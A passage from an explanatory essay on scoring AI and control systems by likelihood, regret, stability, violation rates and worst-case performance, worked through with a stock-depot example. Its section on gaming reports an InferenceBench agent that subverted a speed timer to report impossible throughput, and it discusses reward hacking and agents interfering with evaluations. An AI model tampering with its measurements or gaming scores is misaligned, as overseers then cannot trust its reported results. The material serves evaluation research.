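For example, suppose one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁵. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by a sixth of its size. The forecast p is then about 10⁻⁴·², or 1 in 15,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 3,000 for the riskiest of 100,000.

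In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast from ten points is sensitive to which requests are in the test.

The method also assumes that the test contains the kinds of request that will turn out to be riskiest. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the risk that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The depot has the same problem, since a record of 100s and 300s gives no sign that demand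 could be 1,000.

One way to make forecasts of deployment risk more accurate is to change the model instead of the forecast. During retraining, developers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the results in the deployment. They allow only changes that lower a risk score, because the model could otherwise become predictable by becoming dangerous. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and reduced the worst risks about as much as training directly for safety. The training set must contain the rare kinds of input, so developers still have to think of them or collect enough data to encounter them.

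## What one measure implies about another

Each of the four measures needs its own data, so an evaluator could save a lot of work if a good result on one guaranteed a good result on another. Some such guarantees exist, but they depend on conditions that are easy to violate.

### From regret to stability

The closest link is between regret and stability. Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study systems of the form

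x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where x is the deviation from the target, u is the control action and w is a disturbance of limited size. The policy is u = −Kx, which means the action is always proportional to the deviation. The comparator is the best sequence of actions in hindsight.

Regret is linear if there are constants C₀ and C₁ such that regret over T steps never exceeds C₀ + C₁T, whatever the disturbances. If A, B and K stay the same over time, a policy has linear regret if and only if the system is asymptotically stable under it. This theorem also requires that some policy of this kind can stabilise the system, and that the cost keeps growing as the state moves away from the target.

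The proof has two halves:

1. In a stable system, the effect of each disturbance dies out. The deviation therefore stays within limits, as does the cost per step, and total cost grows at most in proportion to T. Regret cannot exceed total cost, so it is linear too.
2. In an unstable system, a steady push in the wrong direction produces a deviation that grows at least in proportion to t. With a squared cost, the total then grows at least like T³. The comparator's total grows only like T, because a stabilising policy exists, so the regret cannot be linear.

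One simulation compared three controllers for the same system, with largest closed-loop eigenvalues of 0.84, 1 and 1.04. Over horizons of up to 100 steps, average regret levelled off under the first controller and kept rising under the other two.

The theorem implies little about how well a stable system performs. Always ordering 100 at the original depot is stable but adds 402 to regret every day, and researchers who study learning would call this linear regret a failure. The theorem is also hard to apply to a test result, because the limit on regret must hold for every horizon and every permitted disturbance. For example, in the first ten days after a surge at the overcorrecting depot, the sum of squared shortfalls is only about 1.5 times as large under the unstable rule (k = 1.05) as under the stable one (k = 0.95). After 100 days it is more than 100 times as large.

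### How discounting hides instability

Karapetyan and colleagues also give a counterexample in which future costs are discounted, so the cost at step t is multiplied by α^t, with α below 1. The controller minimises this discounted cost when there are no disturbances. If α is small enough, the system under that controller can be unstable and still have linear regret.

The depot shows how this can happen. With k = 1.05, the squared swing in stock grows by about 5% a day. If the manager discounts costs by 10% a day, the discounted cost of the swing is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 each day, so it shrinks while the swing grows. By day 100, a cost counts for less than 0.003% of the same cost on the first day. With a milder discount of α = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the discounted cost of a growing swing shrinks only if the swing grows by less than about 0.5% per step.

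The theorem fails in the same way if costs are capped. If no day can cost more than 60,000, every policy has a regret of at most 60,000 a day, whether it is stable or not. Many results about regret assume bounded costs. The theorem also requires a comparator that can stabilise the system. For example, the rule with k = 1.05 has negative regret when compared with k = 1.1, although both are unstable.

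### When good prediction gives stability

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends the link to a broad class of nonlinear systems with random noise. At each step, the controller fits a model to all the data so far and chooses the action that would put the next output on target if the model were right. Li defines regret as the sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and the true model's. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average squared outputs and actions stay bounded, and the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest achievable level. Li proves that the controller meets this condition under certain assumptions about the system.

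Regret in this sense is a prediction score. For Gaussian noise with fixed variance, it is proportional to the total KL divergence along the system's own path. A good enough likelihood therefore implies stability here, provided that the evaluator measures it on the situations the system reaches, at the time it reaches them.

Li shows that a good fit to past data does not guarantee stability. Suppose the output starts at 1, the target is 0, and each new output equals the action. The controller's model wrongly predicts that, when the output is 1, the system will subtract twice that output from the action. The controller therefore takes the action 2 to reach 0, but the output becomes 2. The next model corrects the error at 1 but makes a similar one at 2, where there are no data yet, so the controller takes the action 4. The output doubles at each step, although every model fits all past observations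 perfectly. Li's theorem rules this out by requiring the model's parameters to lie in a known, bounded set.

The guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. Under favourable noise, Li's upper bound on average regret falls roughly as T^(−2/(d + 2)), where T is the number of steps and d is the number of parameters. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as many steps with 10 parameters and about 10¹⁵¹ times as many with 1,000. Li proves that these rates cannot be improved in general for this controller, though a particular system may learn much faster.

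### Lowest worst cost or lowest worst regret

Regret and worst-case performance can recommend different actions even when there are only two actions and two possible states of the world.

| Action | Cost in state 1 | Cost in state 2 | Worst cost | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

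Minimising the worst cost selects Y, and minimising the worst regret selects X. Y costs 10 less than X in the bad state but 90 more in the good one. Its average cost is lower only if the bad state has a probability above 90%, though Y could also be the right choice for someone who would be bankrupted by a loss of 100.

An action's worst regret does limit its worst cost. The cost in any state is the lowest possible cost in that state plus the regret, so an action with a worst regret of R has a worst cost at most R above the lowest achievable worst cost. X has a worst regret of 10, and its worst cost is exactly 10 above Y's. A low worst cost does not limit regret in the same way, since Y has the lowest worst cost and a regret of 90.

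Random choice can reduce the worst regret further, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows for cases where neither of two treatments is clearly better. In the table, choosing X with 90% probability lowers the worst expected regret from 10 to 9.

Subtracting the unavoidable loss can also make policies easier to tell apart. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) compares methods for choosing a path of interest rates when the economy's response is uncertain. On worst-case loss, two methods scored 101.0 and 103.8. The same extreme assumption about the economy determined the worst case in 98% of simulated draws, and it led to a large loss whichever path was chosen. On worst-case regret, which subtracts that shared loss, the two methods scored 26.5 and 49.5.

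Minimising worst-case regret can be just as cautious as minimising worst-case cost. If demand at the depot could reach 1,000, ordering 998 units gives the lowest worst-day cost. It also gives the lowest worst-day hindsight regret, because a planner who knew tomorrow's demand would have no costs on any day, so regret equals cost.

### Guarantees for every size of set

Both approaches need a set of conditions, and an evaluator often doesn't know how large to make it. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, look for a decision that does reasonably well for every size. They define the adversarial regret of a decision x, for a set of size γ, as

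A(x, γ) = (worst cost of x over the set) − (lowest worst cost that any decision could achieve over the same set).

The method finds the decision x with the smallest α such that A(x, γ) ≤ α × φ(γ) for every γ, where φ sets how much extra cost is acceptable as the set grows.

Suppose the depot knows only that the chance of a surge is no higher than some limit, and that this limit is between 0 and 2%. With φ = 1, the method gives an order of about 266.

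| Order | Adversarial regret if the limit is 0 | Adversarial regret if the limit is 2% | Largest for any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 266 | 166 | 167 | 167 |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

At the true surge rate of 1%, getting this protection by ordering 266 costs about 266 a day, compared with 198 for ordering 300. A depot with good evidence about the surge rate would do better to use that evidence.

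Kurtz and van Parys argue that ordinary minimax regret can be too optimistic because it counts a missed saving in a good scenario as heavily as an avoidable loss in a bad one. In their example of choosing a site for a delivery hub, at every set size, the site with the lowest worst-case regret had a higher worst-case cost than the site chosen by trusting the forecast.

Another test of the new method involved choosing among 50 items with uncertain costs. Standard worst-case optimisation best balanced average and worst-case results when its uncertainty set was so small that it contained none of the training data and its formal guarantee covered none of the test cases. The new method had a better balance on bell-curve data and tighter guarantees for nearly all test cases, but took about 6 seconds per problem instead of 1 or less. When a few costs were extremely large, several versions of the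 new method did worse in the worst case than most alternatives.

The method does not guarantee a small α, and someone still has to choose φ and a way to measure the size of a set. But its adversarial regret is usually easier to compute than ordinary worst-case regret, which is intractable for many linear problems. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical policy choice, notes that researchers often have to settle for upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

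### CVaR of regret

An evaluator can also apply CVaR to regret instead of cost. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the other 10%, when a fast tunnel is open.

| Measure, in minutes | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 30 | 36.5 |
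| CVaR of travel time, worst 10% | 30 | 40 |
| Average regret | 2.5 | 9 |
| CVaR of regret, worst 10% | 25 | 10 |

CVaR of regret is the only one of these measures that favours Route B. Taking Route A on a day when the tunnel is open wastes 25 minutes, while Route B never wastes more than 10. Route B still seems the wrong choice for an ambulance service, which needs to arrive quickly. The measure makes more sense for someone who will be judged against the best result that was possible, such as a fund manager whose clients compare returns.

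Estimating CVaR for each situation from records is difficult because each situation occurs only once. A dispatcher, for example, sees only one of the travel times that a morning's conditions could have produced. Mandi and colleagues therefore calculate CVaR over all recorded situations together. They prove that this value is never lower than the average of the separate CVaRs, so it is a conservative estimate.

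Experiments show that a method with low average regret can still have very high regret in its worst cases. The experiments used data sets in which some options were attractive on average but occasionally very bad, and compared three training methods by the average of the worst 10% of regrets.

| Task | Squared error | SPO+, aimed at average regret | Reweighted towards high regret |
|---|---|---|---|
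| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

Training for average regret roughly doubled the tail regret compared with training for accurate prediction. The method that gives more weight to high-regret examples did best, although its lead over squared error on the shortest-path task was within the variation between runs. On standard data without the occasional large costs, it did no better than SPO+.

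### Violations, inaction and combined scores

A policy that never violates a constraint can still have very large regret, as when the depot keeps within a cap on order size by ordering nothing. A policy can also have no regret and still violate a constraint. If a missing unit cost 50 instead of 300, always ordering 100 would have no regret, but customers would still go short on 1% of days. Regret measures only the difference between the policy and the comparator, which would leave customers short just as often.

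*CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring the risks of AI systems, also points out that low regret does not limit how often a monitor misses dangers. It adds that guaranteeing any such limit would require a safe comparator. At the depot, this means comparing the policy only with orders that leave no customer short.

Evaluators who want a single score must decide how to combine violations with performance. The table applies three methods to imaginary cars on a test route. The weighted sum subtracts 30 points for each collision. The multiplied score multiplies performance by 0.6 for each vehicle collision, the factor used in the Bench2Drive driving test.

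| Car | Route completed | Collisions | Weighted sum | Multiplied score | Limits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100% | 1 | 70 | 60 | Rejected |
| Cautious | 65% | 0 | 65 | 65 | First |
| Parked | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Second |

In a weighted sum, enough progress can always compensate for a collision, and whoever sets the penalty decides how much is enough. Dai and colleagues object to this trade-off in training, writing that "soft penalties are not hard feasibility", and the same objection applies to scoring.

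Multiplying route completion by a penalty for each collision takes fewer points from a car that is already doing badly. A car that finishes the route loses 40 points for its first collision and 24 for its second, while a car that completes half the route loses only 20 for its first. The method does give a parked car a score of zero, even though other methods might award it points for safety.

Checking limits first and then comparing performance fits hard constraints best, because progress can't make up for a violation. But if the cautious car were not in the comparison, the parked car would win. The evaluator therefore needs to include a minimum level of performance among the limits.

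Reporting the measures separately avoids these problems. *DePICT* (2026), a paper on prediction for constrained decisions, reports regret, constraint violations and stability this way. Separate figures also make results easier to explain than a total does, as SafeDrive's unexplained drop in rank illustrates. Someone still has to weigh the measures when different systems do best on different ones.

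### The objection from human choices

The strongest objection to the proposal is that these measures replace a score anyone can calculate with four that depend on judgement. A developer can choose the cost function, comparator, constraints and test conditions to suit its own system, and two honest evaluators can reach opposite conclusions.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) shows that how stable a model appears can depend on how agreement is measured. It repeated 100 ranking tasks to check whether a language model gave the same answers each time. The model reproduced 78% of the rankings exactly, but two looser measures of agreement gave 95% and 98.6%. The paper points out that someone who picked either looser measure after seeing the data could have called the model nearly stable.

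Likelihood also involves choices, but a developer can use only some of them to favour a system. Someone decides which outcomes the model should predict and which data to test it on, so a developer can still pick favourable test data. Log loss also weights mistakes in a particular way, which amounts to an assumption about how much different mistakes harm users. That weighting is the same for every system, so a developer cannot adjust it to favour one.

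A second reply is to fix the choices before the test. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* set a threshold of 99% exact agreement in advance, so the result counted as a clear failure. This prevents people from choosing a measure after seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing badly beforehand. It helps if someone other than the developer chooses, as with the reliability rules for power grids.

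Evaluators can also check how far the conclusion depends on the choice. Ordering 300 at the depot is cheaper than ordering 100 whenever a missing unit costs more than 99, so a manager who is sure the cost is above 99 does not need to know whether it is 200 or 500. This seems the best of the replies, because it often turns a difficult question about values into an easier one. If the ranking changes within the plausible range, the evaluator has found a disagreement about what matters that a likelihood score would have left hidden.

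The objection is strongest when a model has many unknown users, because no single cost function suits them all. It is weaker for a system with a known job. Anyone who lets software order stock, for example, has already accepted some trade-off between waste and shortages, whether or not they write it down.

### The objection from gaming

A measure that predicts good performance may stop doing so once a system is trained to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model can produce three answers:

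| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use, the score tracks quality closely, with a correlation of about 0.88, but a model trained to maximise the score would always give the third answer, which is the worst. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the gap between a score and true quality widened as the pressure to optimise grew.

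All four measures can improve without the system getting better at its task. A developer can lower measured regret by choosing a weak comparator, and improve the measured worst case by leaving difficult conditions out of the tests. A system can reduce constraint violations and swings in its behavior by doing very little.

Likelihood has an advantage here because log loss rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. This protection against gaming assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. A system that acts can improve its likelihood by making its surroundings easier to predict, as when the depot orders 100 every day and its sales never vary. Gaming is therefore a reason to be cautious about any score for an autonomous system, rather than to prefer likelihood.

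Using several measures makes gaming harder. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models gaming as moving effort from what the evaluation doesn't measure to what it does, so measuring more of what matters leaves fewer places to reduce effort unnoticed. But the paper also suggests, without proving it, that a sufficiently capable agent might interfere with the evaluation itself, in which case broader measurement may not help.

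*InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to make a language model run faster without losing much accuracy. One agent subverted the speed measurement, so its server reported an impossible 118 million tokens a second. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers when it needed 121.6. Checking limits first did not catch the problem because no limit covered tampering with the timer.

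Another defence is to keep a trusted reference hidden from the system. *OPERA* (2026), which tests agents that run optics experiments, uses such a reference to count the cases where the score rises without any physical improvement. This works only while the reference stays secret and accurate, and a check done once can go out of date. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) studies how much quality people lose by trusting an automatic evaluator to pick the best system. On machine translation data, a limit on that loss calculated from one year's results held the next year in only 39 of 55 cases, while a looser limit held in 53.

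### The measures side by side

| Measure | What someone must specify | Data needed | How a finite test tends to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The outcomes to predict and the test data | Recorded outcomes and the probabilities the model gave them | A model that rules out a rare event looks best until the event happens |
| Regret | A cost function and a comparator | The costs of both the policy and the comparator, including how the surroundings would respond to each | The worse policy looks better if no rare, costly event occurs |
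| Stability | The quantities that should settle, and the disturbances they should recover from | The system's equations, or long runs with deliberate disturbances | Slow growth looks like ordinary variation, and large disturbances may be absent |
| Violation rate | The constraints, what counts as a breach, and the denominator | Many independent runs and a reliable way to detect breaches | A clean record suggests a rate of zero, and runs with a shared cause of failure look like independent evidence |
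| Worst-case performance | A cost function and a set of conditions or probability distributions | A simulator or model that remains accurate under those conditions | The search misses the worst condition, so the result is too optimistic |
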